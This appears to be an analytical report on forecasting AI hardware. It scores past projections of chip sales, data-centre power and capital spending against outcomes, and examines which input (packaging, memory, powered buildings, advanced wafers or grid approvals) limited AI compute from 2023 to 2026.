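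The most recent forecasts differ widely. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF projected that US data centres would need 194 GW by 2035, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*. This was 83% more than the firm had projected six months earlier, which implies an earlier estimate of about 106 GW. The increase is nearly as large as the country's nuclear capacity of 98 GW.

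At least one of BloombergNEF's two forecasts will be badly wrong. Its analysts showed that different firms' forecasts differed by about 100 GW, and said that most of the new project capacity was at an early stage, with few details. They counted 20 data centres cancelled during the year, far fewer than were going ahead. Inside Climate News doubts the projection because AI companies lack a proven way to pay for the expansion, most large projects face local opposition, and new power plants wait years for grid connections. Any of these could prevent the growth, but sceptics could have raised similar objections to the growth that has already happened.

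### Which errors could recur with AI

The error in solar forecasts is most likely to recur in estimates of power supply. A forecaster who assumes every data centre must wait for a gas turbine or a grid connection overlooks the possibility that solar panels and batteries will keep getting cheaper as developers buy more of them. Many factories can make these products, and each new site needs more of the same standard parts.

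Chip supply resembles solar only in part. Most forecasters already assume large yearly gains in computing per dollar rather than fixed costs. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, a pace closer to that of solar factories than of power plants. But chip makers can't turn to another supplier of advanced lithography machines if ASML expands slowly. Even if learning makes each machine more productive, there may be too few machines.

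Ignoring efficiency gains causes a different forecasting error when power is scarce. In the 2010s, data centres mostly did as much computing as customers wanted, so better equipment reduced the electricity they needed, and a forecaster who ignored it would have overestimated their electricity use. If AI developers want more computing than the power supply allows, better chips let them do more with the same electricity. A forecaster who ignores efficiency gains of 40% a year will then underestimate a site's computing by a factor of five after five years.

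Koomey, Schmidt and Das observe that AI researchers have so far used all their efficiency gains to build more capable systems, so electricity use has kept rising. They expect companies to pay more attention to costs as AI becomes an ordinary business. If that happens, or if demand for AI weakens, efficiency could reduce electricity use, as it did after 2005.

New uses of AI can make forecasts of both chips and power wrong. Mytton points out that AI has quickly moved from chat to models that reason at length, then to agents that carry out many steps for each request. Agents also need more ordinary processors, which a count of AI chips leaves out. Forecasters can widen their ranges to allow for the next such change, but they can't estimate its size from past equipment sales.

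The incentive to inflate forecasts is stronger for electricity than for chip-making capacity. Utilities can earn a return on plants that turn out to be unnecessary, and Koomey notes that technology companies want power available in case they decide to build. TSMC and the memory makers would lose money on an idle factory, so they have more reason to expand cautiously. Chip customers may still order more than they need during a shortage, for the same reason that developers apply to several utilities.

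These opposite incentives can distort a comparison between the two limits. Suppose power will actually allow 50 GW and chips 60 GW. A forecaster who relies on utility plans that are 40% too high and chip makers' plans that are 20% too low will estimate 70 GW for power and 48 GW for chips. The lower estimate is close to the true limit of 50 GW, but the forecaster will wrongly identify chips, rather than power, as the constraint.

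## How past projections of AI hardware turned out

Most projections of AI hardware are for 2027 or 2030, so only a few shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates. But data on chip sales, power and spending since 2024 is enough to check the growth rates behind several of the longer-term ones.

### How to score a forecast

Anyone scoring a forecast has to compare the same quantity, defined in the same way, at the same date. Epoch AI's sales table, published after its 2024 forecast, shows that Nvidia's sales of dedicated AI chips roughly tripled, from 1.3 million in 2023 to about 3.8 million in 2024. The forecast cited a report that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023. That count covers a broader category, so comparing it with the table's 2024 figure would wrongly suggest that sales were flat.

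A forecast's accuracy also depends on the unit used. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity, measured by the speed of 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. A forecast of 2.6-fold growth would be right for arithmetic speed but far too low for the capacity to run agents.

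The sales figures used to check past projections are also estimates, and they get revised. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the data for late 2025 were incomplete. The later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million.

For quantities that grow this fast, ratios are fairer than differences. A forecast of 50 GW is as wrong when the outcome is 100 GW as when it is 25 GW. To compare forecasts made over different periods, a scorer can spread the error over the years:

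yearly error = (outcome ÷ forecast)^(1/years)

A forecast that is off by a factor of two is off by 41% a year if it was made two years ahead, but only 12% a year if it was made six years ahead.

If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about four outcomes in five should fall inside them. One outcome inside its range is weak evidence of skill, especially if the range is wide. A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple trend fitted to the data available when the forecast was made; otherwise, the extra modelling has not improved the prediction.

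### Epoch AI's chip forecast

Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, including a 44% yearly gain in chip speed, imply that the computing power sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, with a geometric midpoint of 2.3. Epoch AI now estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within the range and 8% a year above the midpoint.

The bottom-up forecast was much better than a simple trend starting in early 2023 and about as good as one starting in mid-2023. Both trends are among the lines fitted earlier to Nvidia's sales up to autumn 2024. The first gave 3.9-fold growth, which is 56% a year too high, and the second gave 2.4-fold growth, which is 4% too low.

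Epoch AI's January 2026 trend estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) was also above the 2.5-fold rate since 2024. Epoch AI described its estimate as growth in total capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales since 2022, so the two rates are comparable. The 2.5-fold rate falls outside the interval because the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting one line to the whole period and does not allow for a change in growth during it.

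The parts of the 2024 forecast were less accurate than the total. In the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about 890,000 Blackwell chips, fewer than the 1.07 million chips it had sold a year earlier. But each Blackwell chip contains two processor dies, so the number of dies rose by at least 67%. The computing power sold rose 2.7-fold, even without the older chips that Nvidia was still selling:

1.67 (more dies) × 1.28 (no slowed-down dies) × 1.26 (faster dies) ≈ 2.7

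The middle factor reflects the H20, the slowed-down chip for China, which made up 25% of Nvidia's sales in the earlier quarter. The last factor is the gain in 8-bit speed of one Blackwell die over an H100, which Nvidia launched about two years earlier. Growth of 44% a year would have doubled the speed in that time. Nvidia therefore raised computing power more by using additional silicon, and less by making each die faster, than the forecast implied. Additional silicon also requires more packaging and memory.

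The forecast for 2030 may be too low even if its growth rates are right. Its median implied a world stock of nearly 400 million H100-equivalents. From 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock would reach that level in early 2029 if yearly additions kept growing 2.5-fold, or around the end of 2029 if they only doubled each year. The median was probably lower than the growth rates suggest because Epoch AI also limited the number of wafers. The forecast's 80% range for a single training run, scaled up in the same way, corresponds to a world stock of about 80 million to 1.5 billion, which would contain most plausible outcomes.

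Epoch AI also correctly predicted which components would limit chip production. It named packaging and memory in 2024, and its March 2026 analysis found that these were the bottlenecks in 2025. Predicting the bottlenecks was a harder test than predicting the growth range, though Epoch AI judged its own forecast.

A forecast based on the wider chip industry did much worse. London Economics International's figures imply that new chips would need about 7 GW in 2025, but the chips sold that year needed roughly 14 to 17 GW.

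### The 30 GW power forecast

Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for US AI data centres by 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023, implies growth of 47% a year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI has since estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. According to Epoch AI's import data, 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If the same share applies to power, the chips in the United States would need about 22 GW, more than three times the forecast path.

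This comparison overstates the gap, because some of the chips were not yet running. If installation takes one or two quarters, the US figure falls to 13–17 GW. Epoch AI elsewhere uses a multiplier of about 2 instead of 2.5, which lowers the bottom of the range to 10 GW. The 3 GW starting figure also excluded cooling and power losses, and excluding them from the US figure leaves about 9 GW. This lowest estimate is still a third above the path.

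One estimate does match the 2024 forecast, but the estimate looks low. Huq (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports that EPRI and Epoch AI put US demand for AI power at 5 GW in August 2025, with more than 50 GW possible by 2030. The path from the 2024 forecast also gives about 5 GW for that month. However, the chips sold by the end of 2024, most of which should have been running by August 2025, would have needed about 13 GW worldwide and 9 GW in the United States.

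The chip-based method's starting estimate doesn't seem too high. The method gives 3.6 GW worldwide for the chips in Epoch AI's table sold by the end of 2023. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites 4.3 GW for that year. Starting from 3.6 GW, the method shows AI power growing about eightfold in two years.

The United States will probably pass 30 GW several years before the forecast date. The chips sold in 2025 alone needed about 12 GW there. If sales in 2026 merely matched those of 2025, the total would pass 30 GW by late 2026, and most of the chips would be running by mid-2027, provided their buyers can find the power.

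Newer projections for 2030 are much higher. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that US AI data centres could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. That is twice the figure Huq reported a year earlier and more than three times the 2024 estimate of 30 GW. These newer figures are still forecasts, so only the power that sites have already connected can show how far off the 2024 estimate was.

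In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI considered a range of growth achievable that would leave between 10 and 130 GW for AI, so 100 GW would be far above the central estimate but still within that range. A forecaster who compared only the central estimates for power and chips would have concluded that power was scarcer than it turned out to be.

### Projections of power from past growth

In January 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, projected AI power demand by extending the growth of chip supply. According to ITU, it projected that the world's AI data centres could need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030, starting from about 21 GW in 2025. Actual demand at the end of 2025 was about 30 GW for all the chips sold, or 18 to 24 GW for those probably in operation.

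A simpler calculation would have given the same starting figure. AI data-centre power rose from 0.4 GW in 2020 to 4.3 GW in 2023, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Two more years at that rate gives 21 GW in 2025. Applying the growth rate in Epoch AI's bottom-up forecast to the same 4.3 GW gives only 9 GW.

RAND's figure for 2027 also looks reasonable. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year and energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, so power demand should grow about 1.9-fold a year. Demand was 18 to 24 GW at the end of 2025, and at that rate it would reach about 60 to 85 GW by the end of 2027. Reaching 327 GW in 2030 would then require growth of about 70% a year for three more years. Whether utilities could supply that much power cannot yet be judged from observed trends.

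The policy institute IFP compared several methods and found that the power needed by AI data centres worldwide could grow by more than 130 GW by 2030. It expected American power generation to grow by only 30 GW. Demand does not need to accelerate to meet the first forecast, since chips sold in 2025 already required about 17 GW. It is too early to judge the forecast for power generation.

The largest single sites have grown faster than *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected. The record for computing in one data centre has risen 3.3-fold a year, compared with the study's projection of 2.5-fold. The record for power has risen 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, compared with a projected 2.0-fold. By Epoch AI's count, the computing record rose from 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 to 300,000 that June. At the study's rate, it would have reached about 270,000.

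Part of the difference may arise because the study counted single supercomputers, whereas the newer series counts whole data centres, which may house more than one. If both newer rates continued to 2030, the leading site would have about four times the projected computing speed and twice the projected power.

Company plans are harder to assess. Epoch AI projects that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, will exceed 9 GW by 2029. In April 2026 Stargate had 0.3 GW in operation and six more US sites under construction. To reach 9 GW by the end of 2029, its capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the record for a single site.

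### What suppliers expected

AI hardware companies also publish growth forecasts. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year for five years, and that AMD expected data-centre chips to grow 70% a year through 2027. Both rates are for revenue. Epoch AI's sales table puts Nvidia's AI chip sales at $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and sales of its Blackwell chips alone at $36 billion a year later. Nvidia's AI chip sales therefore grew by at least 56%, faster than TSMC's forecast rate.

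Nvidia's output of dies grew by at least 67% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, faster than the 35% and 60% yearly growth in volume that Epoch AI had derived from the two forecasts. Epoch AI seems to have subtracted too much growth when it adjusted for higher prices, though one year of one company's sales isn't enough to judge a five-year forecast.

TSMC also underestimated its own packaging expansion. It planned to raise capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would have taken it from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to 37,000 at the end of 2025. The later estimate for the end of 2025 is 65,000 to 75,000, which implies that capacity more than doubled each year on average. Analysts came closer over a shorter period, projecting 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024, about 10% below the later estimate.

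Memory makers' projections came closer. SK Hynix projected that demand for HBM would grow 60% a year, and HBM sales rose 49% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Since suppliers had sold nearly all they could make, demand may have grown faster than sales, so the 49% figure doesn't show that SK Hynix was too optimistic.

### Capital spending

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* projected the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from its past trend alone. Their combined spending had grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4, and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if it kept growing at that rate. Analysts and the companies themselves expected slower growth.

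In February 2026 Epoch AI projected spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that actual spending was $156.1 billion, so the projection was off by less than 1%. This was an easy test, because the quarter was already under way and a forecast of no growth from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been only 10% too low. The figure for the whole year is more informative.

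Analysts have since raised their forecasts towards the trend. Goldman Sachs reported that their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from $465 billion to $527 billion during the third-quarter 2025 earnings season. By August 2026 it was about $800 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The later figure may cover a slightly different group of companies, but that can't explain an increase of more than 50% in nine months.

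Forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025 had also been too low. I/O Fund, an investment site, shows the consensus rising from about $253 billion to $394 billion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the actual figure as $416 billion, 64% above the early estimate.

Extending a trend would not always have given a better forecast. By Vanguard's figures, spending grew only 17% a year from 2020 to 2023, and a forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted $210 billion for 2025, half the actual total. A year later, once the boom was visible in the data, extending 2024's 56% growth would have given $377 billion, only 9% too low.

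The $770 billion isn't certain either. I/O Fund reports that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google spent $301 billion in the first half of 2026 and expect to spend $732.5 billion in the full year. To reach that total, they would have to spend 43% more in the second half than in the first.

The two approaches disagree much more about later years. Vanguard reports a consensus that spending will level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Growth of 72% a year, the more exact rate behind the $770 billion, would bring spending to nearly $7 trillion by 2030. By 2028, actual spending should show which approach was closer.

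### The results side by side

In the table, a forecast is "on course" if its date is still ahead and the outcome so far is within its stated range or within about a quarter of its implied path. It is "running low" if the outcome is above that path by more than this margin.

| Projection | Method | Predicted | Outcome so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024: computing sold | Bottom-up | 1.9 to 2.9 times a year to 2030 | About 2.5 times | On course |
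| H100 sales in 2024, as Epoch AI cited them | Analysts' estimate | 1.5 to 2 million | 2.7 million, including the H200 | Resolved: too low |
| London Economics International, 2025: new AI chips in 2025 | Growth of the wider chip industry | About 7 GW | 14 to 17 GW | Resolved: too low |
| TSMC: packaging capacity | Supplier's plan | 60% growth a year to 2026 | About 120% a year to the end of 2025 | Running low |
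| SK Hynix: HBM demand | Supplier's forecast | 60% growth a year | Sales up 49% in 2025 | On course |
| TSMC: AI server demand | Supplier's forecast | 50% growth a year for five years | Nvidia's chip revenue up at least 56% | On course |
| AMD: data-centre chips | Supplier's forecast | 70% growth a year to 2027 | Same evidence | Too early |
| Epoch AI, 2024: US AI power | Bottom-up | 30 GW by 2030; 6.5 GW at the end of 2025 on this path | 9 to 22 GW at the end of 2025 | Running low |
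| RAND, 2025: world AI power in 2027 | Trend | 68 GW; 21 GW in 2025 | 18 to 24 GW running in 2025 | On course |
| RAND, 2025: world AI power in 2030 | Trend | Up to 327 GW | Same evidence | Too early |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: speed of leading system | Trend | 2.5 times a year to 2030 | 3.3 times | Running low |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: power of leading system | Trend | 2.0 times a year to 2030 | 2.3 times | On course |
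| Analysts: capital spending in 2025 | Consensus | $253 billion at first | $416 billion | Resolved: too low |
| Epoch AI: capital spending in 2026 | Trend | $770 billion | First quarter within 1% | On course |

### Did either method do better?

The bottom-up forecast did about as well as the best simple trend for chips, but clearly worse than extending past growth for power. The difference probably comes more from the inputs than from the method. Epoch AI based its chip growth rates, which ranged up to 100% a year, on manufacturers that were expanding quickly. It took its central power estimate from utilities and analysts, who had planned for the demand they expected before the boom had fully reached them.

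Nearly all the misses in the table are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. If five independent forecasts each had an even chance of being too low, all five would be too low only about 3% of the time. These forecasts aren't independent, though. Stronger demand for AI raised chip sales, data-centre power and capital spending together, so the misses may reflect little more than that one surprise.

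The choice of period also favours trend extrapolation. All of these projections date from 2024 or later, when growth was already fast and stayed fast. But by EPRI's figures, extending the pre-2018 growth in the computing used for the largest training runs to 2025 would have given a figure about 26 times too high.

The sample of forecasts is also biased towards those that people remember and can check. Epoch AI published several of the projections in the table and supplies most of the chip and power data used to score them, so an error in its estimates of chip sales would affect both the forecasts and the outcomes they are scored against. Metered electricity use and companies' audited accounts are more independent, but few operators publish meter readings for single sites, and the accounts include a lot of non-AI spending.

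No forecast in the table has yet been tested by a fall in demand. If demand fell, forecasts that extend past trends would be too high, and the cautious power estimates from 2024 could end up closer to the outcome even though they were no more accurate about the limit on supply.

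## Finding which constraint binds: the evidence of 2023 to 2026

A forecast can predict total compute correctly but be wrong about what limits it, so we also need evidence of which input was scarce at each date. An input binds if more of it would raise output now. Nobody can test this directly across the whole industry, so forecasters rely on indirect signs.

### Four signs of a shortage

| Sign | Why it suggests a shortage | How it can mislead |
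|---|---|---|
| The input's price rises against other inputs | Buyers compete for whatever limits them | Sellers may ration instead, and a seller with few rivals can charge a lot without a shortage |
| Its lead time grows | Orders exceed output | Buyers may place the same order twice |
| Other inputs stand idle | They are waiting for the scarce one | Some equipment always waits for installation |
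| New supply goes into use at once | Buyers were waiting for it | Buyers may be stockpiling, and some factories run nearly full in normal times |

Double ordering can make a small shortage look like a large one. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 chips a month and customers need 120,000. After six months the backlog is 120,000 chips, and a new customer waits about five weeks. If worried customers order 50% more than they need, orders rise to 180,000 a month. The backlog after six months is then 480,000 chips, and the wait is nearly five months. Once supply catches up, customers cancel the extra orders and most of the backlog disappears.

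A forecaster looking for a shortage should check whether lead times are getting longer, not just whether they are long. A transmission line takes about ten years even when nobody else wants one.

Full factories are also weak evidence that chips are the binding constraint. Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, told Scientific American that TSMC can't afford to build a factory and run it below about 80% of capacity. A company that expands this cautiously will usually have little spare capacity.

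Comparing the purchase price of a chip with the rent for a working one can help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of powered buildings. A chip shortage should raise the purchase price. A building shortage should raise the rent, but buyers have no reason to pay more for a chip they can't install. If the rent of a $30,000 H100 rises 30% from $2.40 an hour, the owner earns an extra 72 cents an hour, or about $25,000 over four years. Unless the chip's price rises by a similar amount, most of that gain goes to whoever already has powered space. But Nvidia may hold its prices steady for other reasons, so this comparison can't settle the question alone.

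### 2023 and 2024: packaging and memory

The evidence for a packaging shortage in these years is good. Wafers were plentiful, and Nvidia's yearly chip sales nearly tripled as TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. Sales should grow roughly in step with packaging capacity if packaging is the constraint. But HBM output was also growing, and memory makers had sold nearly all of it until 2026, so the packaging shortage is hard to separate from the memory shortage.

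Prices are less clear evidence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips bought almost no more computing in mid-2024 than at the start of 2023. The amount then about doubled as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A shortage would keep the price of an ageing chip from falling, but so could the lack of a newer one, and Nvidia had no new generation to sell during most of that period.

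The packaging shortage eased before the memory shortage. By late 2025, the four largest US chip designers were using nearly all of the world's HBM but a smaller share of its CoWoS capacity. The 2025 ceilings calculated earlier help explain why, because they were so close that doubling packaging capacity would have raised output by only about a quarter before memory became the limit.

### Late 2025: powered buildings

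In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had run out of GPUs. In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in because he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready. OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, so a shortage of buildings at Microsoft could look like a shortage of chips to OpenAI.

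Executives also have reasons to talk about shortages. A company that can't serve all its customers would rather blame its suppliers than its own planning, and investors like to hear that demand exceeds supply. Nadella's remark is stronger evidence than most because it reflected badly on Microsoft, which had bought chips that were losing value in storage.

The long waits for gas turbines and grid connections support him. Heim said turbine makers were receiving orders for several times their output after a decade of flat sales. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a company that underestimated its needs in 2023 couldn't fix the mistake before late 2025.

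The count of idle chips is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were waiting to be installed at the end of 2025, but this range comes from assuming that installation takes one or two quarters. To detect a shortage of buildings, a forecaster would need to know whether installation was taking longer than before.

Customers kept ordering chips, and memory makers remained sold out. If buildings had been the tightest limit everywhere, customers would eventually have stopped ordering. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which fits a shortage of installed chips, although higher memory costs could have contributed. Most likely, powered buildings limited Microsoft and some other companies, while memory still limited how many chips suppliers could make.

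### 2026: memory and advanced wafers

Memory has the clearest price evidence of any input. The blog post *Is the AI compute crunch here?* shows the price of DDR5, a common type of computer memory, rising from $110 in May 2025 to $415 in December. DDR5 is ordinary DRAM, not the HBM used in AI chips, but manufacturers can switch production between the two, so a shortage of HBM can also raise DRAM prices. HBM prices may respond more slowly because AI chip makers buy much of it in advance.

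Manufacturers can't expand quickly either. Heim said that they lacked clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips, and that the few companies able to build such factories had no free capacity. Analysts estimate that supply will meet about 60% of demand for HBM products at the end of 2027 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). Most of the new factories will open in 2027 or 2028, and the chairman of SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

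The 60% figure should be treated with some caution. Maruccia also reports that manufacturers would have to raise output by about 12% a year to close the gap, and that the research firm Counterpoint expects growth of 7.5%. After two years, that difference would leave supply only about 8% short, not 40%. The growth rates probably cover all memory, while the 60% figure covers only HBM. Estimates of unmet demand also depend on the price analysts assume and may include duplicate orders.

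*Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (Fan, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that memory could be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026. Intel sells processors for computers that need memory, so he was not promoting its products by warning of a shortage. His warning alone would be weak evidence, but it is consistent with the prices and the construction times.

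Advanced wafers became scarce as AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process. TrendForce reported that wafer capacity was already below demand, while the packaging shortage was easing. A forecast that kept the 2024 ranking of inputs would have missed this change. TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on expansion, and customers are still asking for more. There is less evidence on wafer prices than on memory prices, so it is hard to tell which shortage is worse.

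### Why one world limit can be wrong for everyone

Adding up each input worldwide can identify a constraint that limits nobody. Suppose there are two regions and that chips can't move between them, with every input measured by the gigawatts of data centre it could support:

| Input | Region A | Region B | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 GW | 4 GW | 14 GW |
| Power | 5 GW | 12 GW | 17 GW |
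| Buildings | 8 GW | 5 GW | 13 GW |
| Output | 5 GW | 4 GW | 9 GW |

Only 9 GW can run, because power limits region A and chips limit region B. Using world totals instead would give a limit of 13 GW, set by buildings, but more buildings would not help either region. If region A could sell its spare chips to region B, output would rise to 10 GW, and buildings would then limit region B.

China resembles region B. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. US export controls are one reason for these low figures. They also left chips idle elsewhere, including the H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell in 2025.

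Smuggling is further evidence that chips are scarce in China, because people would have little reason to smuggle them into a country that had no power or buildings for them. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 each, that would buy at most about 100,000 H100s, a small number by world standards.

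Companies in the same country also face different limits. In 2026 Anthropic was cutting customers' quotas at busy times. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX had expanded its data centres quickly and was renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX had more computing capacity than it wanted to use, so its limit was closer to a shortage of customers or good uses than to a shortage of chips.

The limit can vary between tasks on the same chips. In Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack, the limit shifts from memory speed to arithmetic speed at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts, but at about 130 users with 25,000-token prompts. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total memory speed is growing 4.1-fold a year and its total arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, so the balance between them will keep changing.

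A calculator that gives a single bottleneck for the world hides these differences. In April 2026, when memory makers were sold out, the teaching tool on the Stanford course site gave energy as the bottleneck. It could not show the memory shortage because it includes the growth of memory speed but not the quantity of memory that factories can make.

### Why GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5

The largest training runs are another test of the ceilings. If chips or power limited their size, we would expect developers to have been training models about as large as their computers allowed, but for much of 2024 and 2025 they were not.

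Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judges that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor. Earlier versions had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers first pre-train a model to predict large amounts of text, then refine it in post-training. Until recently, pre-training took about 100 times as much computing as post-training. From September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason made post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could reduce the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million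 of post-training matches one that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that this would have taken too many experiments and too much time, and that OpenAI didn't have enough good post-training data. Experiments on larger models are also slower and more expensive. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023.

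The cost of serving customers probably mattered too, although Epoch AI is unsure how much. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and ten times as much per output token. A developer pays the extra cost of serving a larger model on every request, so if it has many users, a smaller model can be the better choice even when the larger one is affordable to train.

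OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it didn't use less computing overall. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs for its released models cost only about $500 million in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users.

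OpenAI was therefore still short of computing power, but this limited the number of experiments and the service to customers more than the size of the final run. A forecaster might have inferred a limit on chips or power from GPT-5 alone, or expected a much larger model from OpenAI's total spending alone.

Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, which would multiply it by about 56 over the same period, but those runs didn't always produce the best models. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's scale each month. At that rate, a run 100 times as large would take a little over four months.

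### Estimates for the models of 2026

Epoch AI expected larger training runs to return because post-training compute couldn't keep growing so quickly. By one estimate, it was rising tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to the total.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fits that expectation. OpenAI described the model's training as its largest run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days and its operating cost at $500 million to $1 billion, based on $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

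These figures give a rough estimate of the run's total compute. Each Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the run used the equivalent of some 250,000 H100s. If OpenAI achieved 40% of the GPUs' peak 16-bit speed, the total was 8×10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. It could be twice as high if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic. Reasoning training uses chips less efficiently, and if OpenAI achieved only 10% of peak 16-bit speed, the total could be as low as 2×10²⁶ FLOP.

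| Run | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate; the largest run it knew of in July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2×10²⁶ to 2×10²⁷ | Number of GPUs and reported duration |
| Frontier models of 2026 | 1.3×10²⁷ | A forum author's estimate |
| All of Colossus 2 for 100 days | 5×10²⁷ | Feasible size at 40% of 16-bit speed |

The forum estimate is Nesov's informed guess, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used about that much. If training compute grows fourfold a year and reaches 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, it passes through about 8×10²⁶ in 2026, so the largest runs seem roughly in line with Epoch AI's 2024 forecast.

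They are on that path while using a much smaller share of the world's chips than the forecast assumed could be available. Astra's 250,000 H100-equivalents were about 2% of the computing in operation at the end of 2025, and about 14% of OpenAI's own. Money was not the limit either, since OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026 and even a $1 billion run would be 2% of that.

The site may have been the binding constraint. Infobae allows 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs and adds 50% for cooling and other systems. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs need about 0.3 GW, which is what Stargate had in operation in April 2026. Jensen Huang has said that 400,000 GPUs are planned for what comes next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and Infobae estimates they will need 1.2 GW. OpenAI could have used several sites, as it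 did for GPT-4.5 when no single cluster was large enough. But training across sites is harder, so OpenAI may have sized Astra to fit the site it had.

Nesov points to another limit, the memory of the machines that serve the finished model. To answer users quickly, a developer has to fit the model into a small number of linked racks. He estimates that the largest practical model rose from about 1.1 trillion parameters on 2024 systems to 27 trillion on 2025 systems. If he is right, a developer in 2024 could have trained a model too large to serve at a reasonable speed, which a ceiling based only on training would not have shown.

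### Grid approvals, local opposition and safety pauses

Governments and developers can also stop projects that have enough chips, power and money. The forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that land and energy rules and building times would slow the growth in chips, and that developers might move to countries with fewer rules. World capacity still tripled in 2025, so any such slowdown had not yet shown up in the total.

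Counting turbines and transformers would not capture limits like Texas's pause on grid approvals in August 2026. The pause's effect on each site depends on what else the site still needs. If the grid connection is the last step, a three-month pause delays the opening by three months. If the site's transformers will arrive four months after the planned connection date, the same pause causes no delay. Developers with their own power plants may be able to open anyway. A statewide pause also affects many projects at once.

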